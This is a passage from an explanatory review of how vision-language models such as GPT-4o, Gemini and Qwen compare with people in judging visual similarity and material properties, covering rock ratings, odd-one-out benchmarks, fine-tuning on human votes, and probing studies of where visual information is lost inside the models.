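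People also vary in how much they rely on colour and material. In *The relative contribution of color and material in object selection* (2019), objects differed from a target in colour, from green to blue, and in material, from glossy to matte. Some participants chose almost entirely by colour, some almost entirely by material, and others gave the two nearly equal weight. Pooling 18 people into one embedding could easily obscure a colour grouping that several of them used. The abstract on GPT-4o supports only the narrower conclusion that the model grouped these particular renderings by the absence of colour more than the pooled participants did.

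### Rating rocks one property at a time

Asking about each property separately shows whether an observer missed it or merely gave it little weight, which an odd-one-out choice can't show. In *Comparing perceptual judgments in large multimodal models and humans*, Dickson, Maini and colleagues (2025) used 360 photographs of rocks that 20 people had already rated from 1 to 9 on each of ten properties. They gave nearly the same instructions to GPT-4, GPT-4o and the three sizes of Anthropic's Claude 3 (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus), all released in 2023 or 2024. Most of the properties are ordinary visual ones, but three come from geology: conchoidal fracture (smooth, curved breaks like those in glass), pegmatitic structure (very large crystals) and porphyritic texture (fragments embedded in a fine-grained mass).

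GPT-4o did best overall. The table compares its ratings, made without example pictures, with two human standards. The "single person" column gives the average correlation between each person's ratings and the mean ratings of the other 19. The last column gives the split-half reliability for two groups of ten.

| Property | Single person | GPT-4o | Two groups of ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lightness | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
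| Fine or coarse grain | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Shininess | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Strength of colour | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Porphyritic texture | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Red or green hue | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Conchoidal fracture | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Pegmatitic structure | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Smooth or rough | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Organisation | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

GPT-4o was closer to the human average than a typical person was on seven of the ten properties, and about as close on hue. A researcher who could use only one rater would often do better with GPT-4o than with a randomly chosen person. A group of ten people would still be better on every property.

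The last column understates how much GPT-4o could improve, because each half contains only ten people, while the model's ratings were compared with the average of all 20. The standard correction for doubling the group is 2r / (1 + r), which raises the reliability for conchoidal fracture from 0.86 to 0.92. A perfect predictor of the underlying human average would then correlate with the 20-person average at √0.92, or 0.96. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.82 is 0.14 below that, compared with 0.04 below the uncorrected 0.86.

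Dickson and colleagues expected the models to improve when shown examples of a low, a medium and a high value for each property. GPT-4o's average correlation barely changed, from 0.807 to 0.809, so it seems to have understood most of the properties from the words alone. Its largest change was for roughness, which rose from 0.68 to 0.73. Claude 3 Opus's average rose from 0.42 to 0.57, so part of its low correlation without examples may have come from misunderstanding the question.

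GPT-4's ratings of organisation were harder to bring into line with people's. People appeared to judge whether the whole rock had an orderly pattern, while GPT-4 gave high ratings when small parts of it did. Dickson and colleagues rewrote the instructions to stress global organisation, and separately increased the number of example pictures from three to nine, but neither change helped. This was an informal exploration, and people agreed with each other less on organisation than on any other property. Even so, the rewritten instructions should have made some difference if the wording had been the only problem.

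*Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that leading models of the time, including GPT and Gemini models, came close to people at recognising materials in three-dimensional scenes but did much worse on simpler, abstract two-dimensional textures. Small networks trained specifically for these tasks did well, so the images contained the necessary information. A likely reason is that the materials in scenes are often familiar ones, such as wood or metal, while abstract textures have no names.

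Using a single answer from the model also reduces accuracy somewhat. GPT-4o can return its 20 most probable ratings with their probabilities, and Dickson and colleagues averaged these, giving more weight to the more likely ones. This raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.67 for organisation and from 0.68 to 0.75 for roughness. Unlike a single rating, the average reflects some of the model's uncertainty between neighbouring ratings.

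### Rating rocks for overall similarity

Direct ratings show that GPT-4o can judge lightness or hue when asked, but not whether it uses those properties to decide how alike two rocks are. To find out, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, asked models to rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs of the same 360 photographs on a scale of 1 to 9, without naming any property to compare.

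The researchers used multidimensional scaling to turn each model's ratings into an eight-dimensional space, placing the rock images so that the order of the distances matched the order of the ratings as closely as possible. An earlier study had built a similar space from human ratings. Because the axes of such a space can point in any direction, the researchers used Procrustes analysis to rotate, shift and stretch each model's space to fit the human one as closely as possible. They then correlated the rocks' positions in the two spaces along each human dimension. For comparison, they did the same with distances between images in two networks that give no ratings, a version of CLIP and the image classifier ResNet-50.

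| Source of the space | Lightness | Grain | Shininess | Red or green hue | Average of eight | Human classification explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 89.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout (2025) | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (2025) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 75.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 74.4% |
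| CLIP | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 72.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 55.0% |
| People's ratings | | | | | | 83.5% |

The match is good for lightness, grain and shininess, but not for hue. GPT-4o's direct ratings of hue had correlated with people's at 0.84, but in its similarity space the correlation was only 0.32. It rose to 0.80 when Sanders and colleagues gave the space ten dimensions instead of eight, and two extra dimensions are very unlikely to produce such a large increase by chance across 360 rocks. GPT-4o's similarity judgements evidently reflected hue but gave it little weight. Similarly, colour dimensions were missing for everyday objects, even though a model could use colour when asked.

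The results for strength of colour differed from those for hue. GPT-4o's space separated colourful rocks from grey ones much as the human space did, with a correlation of 0.77. This fits the cluster of colourless materials that Wijntjes and Zhao found in GPT-4o's choices. It also counts against their claim about people, because the human dimension for strength of colour came from people's similarity ratings of the rocks.

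Some loss of colour information may begin in the image encoder. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) compared eleven encoders with a model of how people name colours, in which one colour can belong partly to several categories, such as red and dark red. The study used 330 standard colours, each shown on a shaded sphere. Encoders trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures correlated with the colour-naming model at 0.67. Encoders trained to match pictures with text, which many vision-language models use, correlated at between 0.44 and 0.56. Igali and Shamoi suggest that filling in pixels forces a network to keep exact colours and matching captions does not, though the encoders also differed in other ways. They tested only encoders, and the results for Qwen2.5-VL and GPT-4o's direct ratings show that a full model can retain a good deal of hue information.

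### Can a model's ratings beat people's?

The last column of the table above concerns a different experiment, in which people learned to sort 120 igneous rocks into ten geological types. Sanders and colleagues used each space to predict how often people would assign each rock to each type. They relied on a standard theory of categorisation, which holds that people compare a new item with the examples they remember:

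P(J | i) = (1 − ε) × (Σ_{j in J} s_ij)^γ / Σ_K (Σ_{k in K} s_ik)^γ + ε / 10

P(J | i) is the probability that someone assigns rock i to type J. The similarity s_ij equals exp(−c × d_ij), where d_ij is the distance between rocks i and j. The numerator adds up the similarity of rock i to the remembered examples of type J, and the denominator does the same for all ten types. The researchers fitted three numbers to the data: c, which sets how quickly similarity falls with distance; γ, which sets how decisively people favour the closest type; and ε, the share of pure guesses.

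GPT-4o's space explained 89.1% of the variation in people's classifications, while the space built from people's own similarity ratings explained 83.5%. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the model captured human perception more cleanly than the noisy human ratings. But most pairs of rocks had only one or two human ratings, so GPT-4o's advantage over this sparse data does not show that it represents people's perception better than their own judgments do. When the researchers added five further properties that people had rated directly, and allowed the dimensions different weights, the gap shrank, with GPT-4o's space explaining 92.7% and the human space 92.1%.

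GPT-4o may also have had an advantage unrelated to perception, because its training text must include a lot of geology. If it recognised two photographs as granite, it could rate them as similar for that reason, and this would help to predict the choices of people who had just learned which rocks are granite. Qwen2.5-VL matched people's perceptual dimensions slightly better than GPT-4o did, but its space predicted their classifications much less well, so matching those dimensions is not enough to predict how people classify rocks.

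The same group has since begun training models on human ratings. Indiana University's project page *Learning from infant perspective* describes adjusting a model so that the probability it gives each possible rating of an image matches the share of people who chose that rating. The page has no results yet. If the method works, the model would learn how much people disagree as well as their average rating.

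### The same material in different light

GPT-4o is now an old model, and *AppCon-Bench* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026) includes newer ones. It tested how well 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and 420 people recognise a material when the lighting or the object's shape changes. The pictures came from rendering software, so the questions had correct answers. In the basic task, the model or person saw a reference object and chose which of two others was made of the same material. LLaVA-1.6 34B (2024) scored 50%, the same as guessing. Qwen2.5-VL 32B (2025) scored 61%, and Qwen3.8-27B (2026) scored 77%, close to the human score of 80%. The paper did not test GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so the best current models may do better still.

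Qwen3.8 was right 80% of the time when the light changed and 74% when the shape changed. People did better when the shape changed (83%) than when the light changed (77%). The researchers point out that the unusual shapes they used, such as spheres covered in ridges or bumps, may have put the models at a disadvantage.

Another task showed two objects and asked whether they were made of the same material. Qwen3.8 was right 68% of the time and people 63%, but Qwen3.8 was more likely to answer "same". For some pairs, the material properties differed and the observer, whether a person or Qwen3.8, also reported that the objects differed in both glossiness and how metallic they looked. People still called these pairs the same material 14% of the time, and Qwen3.8 did so 40% of the time. Those answers were wrong but not contradictory, since one material can look glossier in one light than in another.

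Models and people can be compared on how glossy they think objects look, whether or not their answers are correct. People often saw one of two objects as glossier because of the lighting, even when the objects had identical surface properties. Qwen3.8 did this about as often as people, and in the same direction. Both judged objects glossier in the light of a machine shop or a Chinese garden than in that of a small cathedral. Changes of shape affected Qwen3.8 less than people, leading it to report a difference in gloss 22% of the time, compared with 37% for people.

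## How close do recent models come when told what to compare?

GPT-4o gave hue little weight when it compared rocks, but that is hard to call a mistake, because nobody had told the model or the people which property to compare. Naming the property removes much of the ambiguity. If the question is which of three pictures differs most in lighting, a model or person who compares poses is making a mistake. It also makes the test stricter, because recognising the objects or forming a general impression of each picture is no longer enough.

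### A million votes on named aspects

Wang and colleagues built a test of this kind in July 2026, with 1.04 million human votes on 24,342 triplets. Each triplet came with about ten named aspects, such as "dog pose", "sofa fabric" or "shadow direction", and people chose the odd one out for each aspect.

The researchers had a small language model write three versions of a scene description that differed in five to seven properties. For each property, two versions were supposed to match and the third to differ, and which version differed was supposed to vary by property. An image generator, FLUX.1-dev, turned the descriptions into pictures. In their example of a golden retriever in a park, the dog is lying down only in the first picture, the light is overcast only in the second, and the trees have autumn colours only in the third. Random photographs would not have worked, because one of the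 three often stands out in every respect.

Image generators do not follow descriptions exactly, so GPT-5.2 checked the pictures, removed aspects that did not visibly vary, and added others that did. Five workers per triplet then dragged each aspect's label onto the picture that differed most in that respect, or into a "can't tell" bin. If three or more workers chose "can't tell", the researchers dropped the aspect. They acknowledge that a list proposed by models may omit properties that models fail to notice, which would make the test too easy for models.

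The main results come from pair ratings. A model saw two of the three images at a time and rated their similarity in the named respect from 0 to 10, and the researchers averaged its scores over both image orders. They counted the image outside the highest-rated pair as the model's odd one out. Unlike people, the models never saw all three images together in this test, and a third image can help to show what "lighting" refers to in a particular case. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues also showed the models all three images side by side and asked the question the workers had answered. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen worker picked the same image as the model.

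| Model | Rating pairs | Seeing all three images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.4% | 62.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.5% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 54.5% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding 8B | 58.3% | |
| DreamSim | 50.5% | |
| LPIPS | 46.2% | |
| Fine-tuned on the human votes | 64.7% | 65.0% |

LPIPS and DreamSim are older programs that compute how similar two images look. LPIPS was tuned to human judgments of small distortions, and DreamSim to judgments of larger changes in content and layout. Neither can be told which aspect to compare, so each gives the same answer for a triplet whether the question is about pose or colour. They still scored well above the 33.3% expected from guessing, which means that in many triplets one picture stood out in several respects. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best untuned model, scored only eight points higher than DreamSim when it rated pairs. DreamSim scored 65.1%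 when the question was which picture differed most overall.

### How far behind people is that?

Human consensus on this test was 67.5%, which puts Gemini 3.1 Pro 9.1 points behind when it rated pairs. But consensus is not an upper limit, and with only about five votes per question, pairing votes with themselves inflates it considerably. In a panel of n people, one pair in n is of this kind, and removing those pairs gives:

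agreement between two different people = (n × consensus − 1) / (n − 1)

With n = 5 and a consensus of 0.675, the result is 0.594, so two different workers agreed about 59% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with a worker about that often when it rated pairs, and slightly more often when it saw all three images.

With all three images in view, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 3 and 13 points below the highest score possible. That limit is the average share of people who choose the most popular answer to each question. It is at least 65%, because the fine-tuned model reached that score. If two people agree 59.4% of the time, it is at most 75%, which happens when every question splits people 75%, 12.5% and 12.5% (0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125² = 0.594).

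### What fine-tuning changed

Wang and colleagues started from Qwen3-VL-Embedding 8B, an open model that outputs lists of numbers instead of text, and trained it on the votes for 22,157 triplets. They turned its similarity scores into probabilities with the same choice rule that SPoSE uses, after dividing each score by 0.05. The division makes small differences count. If one pair's similarity is 0.1 higher than another's, it becomes 7.4 times as likely to be the pair that stays together. Training then reduced this loss:

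loss = −Σ y_k × log P(k)

Here y_k is the share of workers who chose image k, and P(k) is the probability the model gives it. If four workers chose the left image and one chose the middle, the loss is lowest when the model gives those images probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. So the model learns how divided people are as well as which answer they prefer.

The best version that compares images in pairs scored 64.7%, cutting the gap to the reported consensus from 9.1 points to 2.8. The researchers left the image encoder unchanged because adjusting it as well did not improve the results. It must therefore already have been providing the visual information needed for the higher score. A version trained on a fifth of the data scored 62.8%, so most of the improvement didn't take many examples.

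A better prompt would not necessarily have been enough. In another experiment, the researchers left the model unchanged and learned only how much weight to give each of its internal features. That version scored 45.6%, while the same design with a trainable language model scored 63.8%. The language model had to learn to process the visual information differently, probably because the way it represented "lighting" or "pose" didn't match what people mean by those words. But part of Gemini's shortfall did come from how the researchers posed the question, since showing it all three images added 3.6 points without any training.

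The improvement carried over to other kinds of pictures. Wang and colleagues also asked people to choose between two outputs, judging similarity in a named respect. The outputs came from 17 programs that edit or combine photographs, render scenes from new viewpoints or build 3D models. The fine-tuned model agreed with people 79.3% of the time. GPT-5.4 scored 77.9% when it saw both outputs at once and 73.7% when it rated pairs. Human consensus was 89.3%, or about 85% after removing self-pairs, so even the fine-tuned model did worse than an ordinary person. The true human figure is probably a little lower, because the researchers discarded tied votes.

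How the question was asked mattered far more for some of the smaller models. InternVL3.5 14B, an open model, matched people's choices on 86.5% of the questions about new viewpoints when it saw both outputs together, but on only 23.6% when it rated pairs. Guessing would have given 50%, so it must have systematically given higher ratings to the output that people rejected.

Even after fine-tuning, the model did not fully separate one aspect from another. When asked to compare the number of objects, with a picture of two ducks as the reference, it rated other pictures of two ducks as more similar than pictures of two other things. But it gave a much lower score to a picture with a different number of ducks.

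### Newer models and a simpler aspect

Newer models do not all do better, even on a very simple version of the task. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) showed models three coloured squares and asked which was least similar in colour to the other two. They derived the human answers from an earlier study in which 20 people judged how similar the colours were, counting the square outside the most similar pair as the odd one out. The models also chose the odd one out in 500 THINGS triplets without being told what to compare.

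| Model | Colour named | Objects, no aspect named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 76.7% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.5% | 56.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.5% | 51.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.8% | 48.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.3% | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31.9% | 41.3% |
| Always choosing the best single position | 35% | 39% |

The colour test had only 120 triplets, so each score could be off by up to nine points in either direction, which is far too little to explain the 32-point difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro. Poor vision in general is also an unlikely explanation, because in the same study Gemini 3.5 Flash identified 82% of objects from their silhouettes, compared with 72% for people. Some models may have reasoned at length before answering while others replied at once, but Athreya and Malladi did not test this. Whatever the cause, a single score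 for "GPT" or "Gemini" would be misleading.

The two columns don't show how much naming an aspect helps, because the pictures and human answers also differ between them. For the objects, the between-person ceiling of about 68% is more appropriate than the within-person ceiling of 86.3% that Athreya and Malladi use, because most THINGS triplets have an answer from only one person. GPT-5.5 got about two thirds of the way from chance to the 68% ceiling.

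Even the newest models sometimes misread a picture, which would undermine any comparison of it. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) contains 2,876 visual questions, each of which three people had independently answered correctly. GPT-6 Astra got at least one of three attempts right on 65.6% of them, the best result among eight models. It scored 65.4% on questions about colour and 27.5% on counting. The researchers had removed questions that were easy for models, so these figures overstate how often a model errs on ordinary pictures. None of the questions tests similarity directly, but colour and number are among the aspects that Wang and colleagues asked about.

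### Choosing between two images

An older test leaves the aspect open but uses pictures on which people rarely disagree. NIGHTS, the dataset behind DreamSim, has 20,019 triplets according to *DiffSim* (2024). Each contains a reference image and two variations, with human votes on which variation is closer. BLINK, a collection of visual tasks that people find easy, includes 135 questions from the same source under the name Visual Similarity. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Blink*, reported these scores:

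| Who answered | Visual Similarity |
| --- | --- |
| People | 96.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 80.7% |
| GPT-4V | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 72.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 72.6% |
| Gemini Pro | 52.6% |
| Guessing | 50.0% |

These scores date from the spring of 2024 and are now of historical interest. The human score is the average score of two members of the research team. The way the images were presented mattered here too. In a separate run, GPT-4V's score fell from 83% to 71% when the researchers joined the images into a single picture.

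The task has 135 questions, so each is worth 0.7 percentage points, and the task cannot separate models of similar ability. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) reports that a model with 241 billion parameters scored 4.4 points below one with 38 billion, a difference of only six questions. The larger model missed 23 questions that the smaller one got right, and got 17 right that the smaller one missed, a split that could easily arise by chance.

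The full NIGHTS test set, with 2,120 triplets, gives a better idea of what is now possible. Wang and colleagues report 87.9% for Qwen3-VL-Embedding 8B and 94.0% for their fine-tuned version, which was not trained on NIGHTS. DreamSim, which was trained on NIGHTS, scored 96.2%. These are embedding models and a specialised metric, so their scores do not show how well a current GPT, Claude or Gemini model would do when answering in text.

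High scores on BLINK also call for some caution, because some vision-language models have NIGHTS in their training data. To avoid this problem, *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* (2025) removed every NIGHTS triplet containing a near-copy of a BLINK image before training its model.

### A picture in place of a named aspect

Another picture can also indicate what to compare. A horse-drawn cart goes with a canoe if the comparison is about vehicles, but with a dog if it is about animals. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, April 2026) added a fourth image as context. When that image was a deer, people chose the canoe as the odd one out.

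They worked with image encoders, not full vision-language models. An encoder normally gives each image a fixed list of numbers, so the similarity of two images never changes. Born and colleagues trained a small network that turns the context image into a matrix A, and computed similarity as:

s_ij = x_iᵀ A x_j

Here x_i and x_j are the lists for the two images, and A sets the weight of each feature. In an invented example with two features, animal and vehicle, the dog is (1, 0), the canoe (0, 1) and the cart (0.6, 0.8). If both weights are 1, the cart has a similarity of 0.8 to the canoe and 0.6 to the dog, so the dog is the odd one out. Suppose the deer doubles the weight of the animal feature and halves that of the vehicle feature. The cart's similarity to the dog then rises to 1.2, its similarity to the canoe falls to 0.4, and the canoe becomes the odd one out.

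| Encoder | Unchanged | Trained without context | Trained with context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| ViT | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| DINOv2, already tuned to human judgments | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |

Context added between seven and ten points for these encoders, including the one already tuned to human judgments. Part of the gain comes from how Born and colleagues built the test. People saw a central image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it, but were never asked to pick an odd one out. The researchers combined the two chosen images with one of the rejected images and counted the rejected image as the odd one out. A model could therefore do well by finding the picture least like the context, without comparing the other two with each other. The researchers note that people never said the two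 chosen images resembled each other.

### Models as judges of compressed images

Developers already use vision-language models as similarity judges. Image compression discards detail, ideally the detail people are least likely to miss. *VLIC* (Sargent, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare an original image with two reconstructions of it. The model first described each image and any visible faults, then rated which reconstruction was closer on a scale from −5 to 5. Sargent and colleagues repeated the comparison with the reconstructions in the opposite order and with different random seeds, then trained their compression system to favour the winners.

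On BAPPS, the collection of human choices used to develop LPIPS, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.4%, LPIPS 69.6% and people 74.0%. Roughly matching a specialised metric is a good result for a model with no training for this task. But on the researchers' own compressed images, LPIPS clearly beat Gemini, 92.3% to 83.8%. People scored only 72.2% on those images. The programs' large lead over people suggests that the researchers calculated human and program scores differently, so it is safer to compare the two programs with each other than with people.

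Sargent and colleagues trained only on pairs for which Gemini and LPIPS chose the same winner. To measure what Gemini added, they also trained a version with LPIPS as the only judge, had people compare the results, and converted those comparisons into Elo ratings. At the stronger compression setting, the version with both judges scored 858 and the version with LPIPS alone scored 838, a lead that corresponds to winning about 53 comparisons in 100. At the weaker setting, the lead was nine points, or about 51 in 100.

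## Why do the models' choices differ from people's?

Suppose people shown two red mugs and a blue one pick the blue one as the odd one out, but a model picks a red one. The image encoder may not have recorded the colours, or it may have recorded them but the language model did not use them. The model may also have relied on general information about mugs from its training, or favoured whichever picture came third. The choice looks the same in every case, so to find the cause, researchers have to examine the model's internal numbers or change one part of its input at a time.

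### Is the information in the encoder?

Linear probing is the standard way to find out whether an encoder has recorded a property. Researchers run many pictures with known answers through the encoder, save the list of numbers x that it produces for each one, and train a very simple classifier on those lists. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether two circles overlap, the classifier computes

score = w · x + b

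and answers yes if the score is above zero. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b but leaves the encoder alone. A weighted sum can't work out anything complicated, so if the probe is right about new pictures, the information must already be in the lists in an easily usable form. A failure tells us less, because the encoder may have stored the property in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

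Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, tested whether the image encoders of two small open models, LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B and Phi-3.5-vision, captured whether two circles overlapped and whether two bent lines crossed zero, one or two times. They trained classifiers, called probes, on the encoders' output for several thousand pictures of each kind. The probes were right about at least 99.4% of new pictures. The models themselves got 73% and 84% of the circle questions right (guessing gives 50%) and 33% and 38% of the line questions (guessing gives 33%). The probes did just as well on the output of the network that connects the encoder to the language model, so the information had reached the language model.

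The comparison favours the probes, since nobody had trained the models on circles and lines. But the same researchers found other evidence that points to the language model. Two versions of LLaVA-OneVision have identical encoders, so the encoder can't explain why the one with the larger language model (72 billion parameters against half a billion) was much better at naming a letter with a red circle around it.

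Encoders do have weaknesses of their own. For example, those trained to match pictures with captions keep less exact colour information than those trained to fill in missing pixels. An encoder also usually processes a picture without using the question, so it can't prioritise the details the question is about, such as the gap between two circles or the fabric of a sofa. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suggest this as a cause of the errors, although their probes show that the encoders' output still contained information about the gap between the circles.

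Image size can also matter. *SemVink* (2025) reports that models missed hidden content in optical illusions at full size but recognised it once the researchers shrank the images. Shrinking only removes information, so the content must have been in the full-size images, where repetitive detail seems to have obscured it.

### Comparing encoders with complete models

For some tasks, an encoder's outputs can be compared directly, without training a probe. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) computed the cosine similarity between the lists of numbers that an encoder produced for different pictures, or for different points in them. Cosine similarity treats two lists as vectors and divides their dot product by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

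One task was an odd-one-out test with a correct answer. Three or four pictures showed objects from varying angles, and one picture showed a different object from the rest. The researchers chose the picture with the lowest average similarity to the others as the odd one out. With three pictures, this always leaves the most similar pair. Picture k's average similarity to pictures i and j is (s_ik + s_jk) / 2, which equals (T - s_ij) / 2, where T is the sum of all three similarities. The average is therefore lowest when s_ij is highest.

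The table shows results for the encoder DINOv2, first alone and then as part of a vision-language model built on Vicuna, a 2023 language model. In the last column, the model received a blank picture.

| Task | Guessing | Encoder alone | Complete model | Blank picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find the different object | 25–33% | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |
| Match a painting's style | 50% | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
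| Match the same point in two photographs of a scene | 25% | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Match parts of similar objects | 25% | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Match parts with the same use | 25% | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Say which object is nearer | 50% | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |

The encoder needed extra training only for the task about nearness. In most rows, the complete model did about as well with the picture as without it, or worse. The pattern was similar for three other encoders, including CLIP, and for three widely used models of the time (Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL).

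Fu and colleagues then looked for where the information was lost. The cosine method still worked on the numbers inside the language model, so the information had not disappeared on the way. On some tasks the method's accuracy dropped sharply, but only in the last layer. Next they searched automatically for a better prompt by putting trainable vectors in front of the question, but accuracy barely rose. Finally they trained the encoder, the connecting network and the language model separately on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting the same number of parameters each time. Training the language model usually helped most. The gain was smaller on the odd-one-out task, possibly because the training pictures differed from the test pictures.

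These were weak models by current standards, but newer ones show the same pattern to a lesser degree. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu et al. (2026) used a model's attention, which determines how much each part of the input contributes to its calculations, to find the relevant regions of a picture. They then masked the picture to highlight those regions. This raised accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models without further training, so the models had located evidence they were not fully using.

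### Properties without names

A language model has to relate what is in the picture to words, which is easy for a bicycle pedal and hard for the joint between two tubes of the frame. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference accounts for the lost information. They marked a point, shape or face in one picture and asked models to find its match among four candidates in another, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL 8B, a model from 2025. The last column shows the accuracy from comparing the model's internal numbers directly.

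| What the model had to match | Answering at once | Reasoning first | Internal numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object parts with common names | 53.8% | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| Object parts without names | 40.3% | 47.9% | 61.6% |
| Common shapes, such as stars | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Random squiggles | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% |
| Celebrities' faces | 83.9% | 85.2% | 92.8% |
| Unknown faces | 65.7% | 63.8% | 74.1% |

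For object parts with names, the model's better answers came within about three points of its internal numbers. The gap was 14 points for parts without names and 29 for squiggles. Written reasoning lowered accuracy on the squiggles by 19 points, probably because the model described them inaccurately and then compared the descriptions. Faces fit the explanation less well, because the gap was about eight points for both celebrities and strangers. The model's internal numbers were also less reliable for strangers. The researchers reported the best layer for each test, which gives the last column a small advantage.

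Shahgir and colleagues observed this naming with a method called logit lens. It converts the numbers a model has computed for a patch of the picture at a given layer into the word the model would produce if it stopped there. In Gemma 3 12B, a patch from a star gave unrelated words such as "and" for about the first 30 layers, then "triangle" and "pointed", and finally "star", while squiggles led to no word that named the shape.

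When the researchers taught models invented names for the squiggles, accuracy rose substantially. Training directly on the matching task worked even better, and those models showed less sign of using names. A model can evidently learn to compare pictures without words, but its usual training does little to encourage this. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that their model got better at judging pose or lighting when they trained its language model but not its encoder.

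### Do pictures and words line up?

The connecting network would have a simple job if pictures and words had the same similarity structure. Write v_A and v_B for the encoder's lists for two concepts, such as cat and dog, and w_A and w_B for the lists a text model gives their names. If

v_A · v_B = w_A · w_B

for every pair of concepts, then a rotation can turn each picture list into the matching text list. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, tested whether the condition holds, using photographs with captions written by people. Two text models gave similarities that typically differed by 0.05, and two vision models differed by about 0.07. Between a vision model and a text model the typical difference was about 0.17. In one case, the captions of two photographs of small birds on branches had a similarity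 of 0.97, while the photographs themselves had one of −0.06.

The researchers argue that this mismatch is a property of pictures and captions, so larger models won't remove it. The word "green", for example, doesn't convey the exact shade.

They also argue that no linear map can connect the two kinds of list, because analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman" hold far more often in text models than in vision models. However, analogies that hold only in text rule out only a linear map from text to pictures, because a linear map can discard differences but can't create them. A vision-language model needs a linear map from pictures to text.

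Their training experiment is more convincing. They built a version of LLaVA-1.5 7B from an encoder that could classify objects such as pizzas and umbrellas and a language model that could use the words for them, but removed every example of those objects from the data used to connect the two. The model named the objects in 21.5% of pictures, compared with 87.3% when the examples were included. It described a pizza as a round pie with a crust. So a model can fail to name something that its encoder can classify and its language model has a word for, if too few training examples link the picture with the word. The same may happen with details such as exactly how light falls on a sofa, which appear in captions less often than pizzas do.

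Gideoni and colleagues also trained 37 LLaVA models with different encoders. The models tended to do better on four tests that vision-language models often fail, including the circles and lines, when the encoder and the language model placed more of the same items close together. Performance on two reasoning tests was almost unrelated to this match. The researchers note that they have not shown that a closer match would reduce the errors, and other causes probably contribute. Training on the matching task reduced errors in the experiments with squiggles, so the errors may not persist even if the mismatch does.

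### When the answers match people better than the features do

In all these experiments, the language model failed to use good visual information. Du and colleagues' results for Qwen2-VL 7B seem to show the opposite. Similarities derived from the model's odd-one-out choices correlated with human ones at 0.70, while those based on cosine distances between its internal features correlated at only 0.42. For the text-only Llama 3.1, the two methods gave nearly the same result (0.51 and 0.49).

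The results are consistent with each other. A simple comparison of features gives only a minimum for how much information they contain, because another method might extract more. When that minimum is well above the model's score, as with the squiggles, the model isn't using some of that information. A minimum below the model's score, as with Qwen2-VL, doesn't show that the features lack information. Cosine similarity also weights every feature equally, while people weight some properties far more than others.

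The tasks also require different information. Matching squiggles or finding the same point in two photographs requires visual detail but no knowledge of the world. THINGS consists entirely of objects with names, and people group them largely by what they are. Describing pictures in words loses detail needed to match squiggles but keeps most of what people use to compare a candelabra with a cat.

Similarities computed from text descriptions can match people's judgments even better than those computed from the images. Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, used data from eight people who had arranged 100 photographs so that similar ones lay close together. The researchers had vision-language models describe each photograph and gave the descriptions to models that process only text. Some of the resulting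 similarities matched the human arrangements better than those from any of the six vision networks tested.

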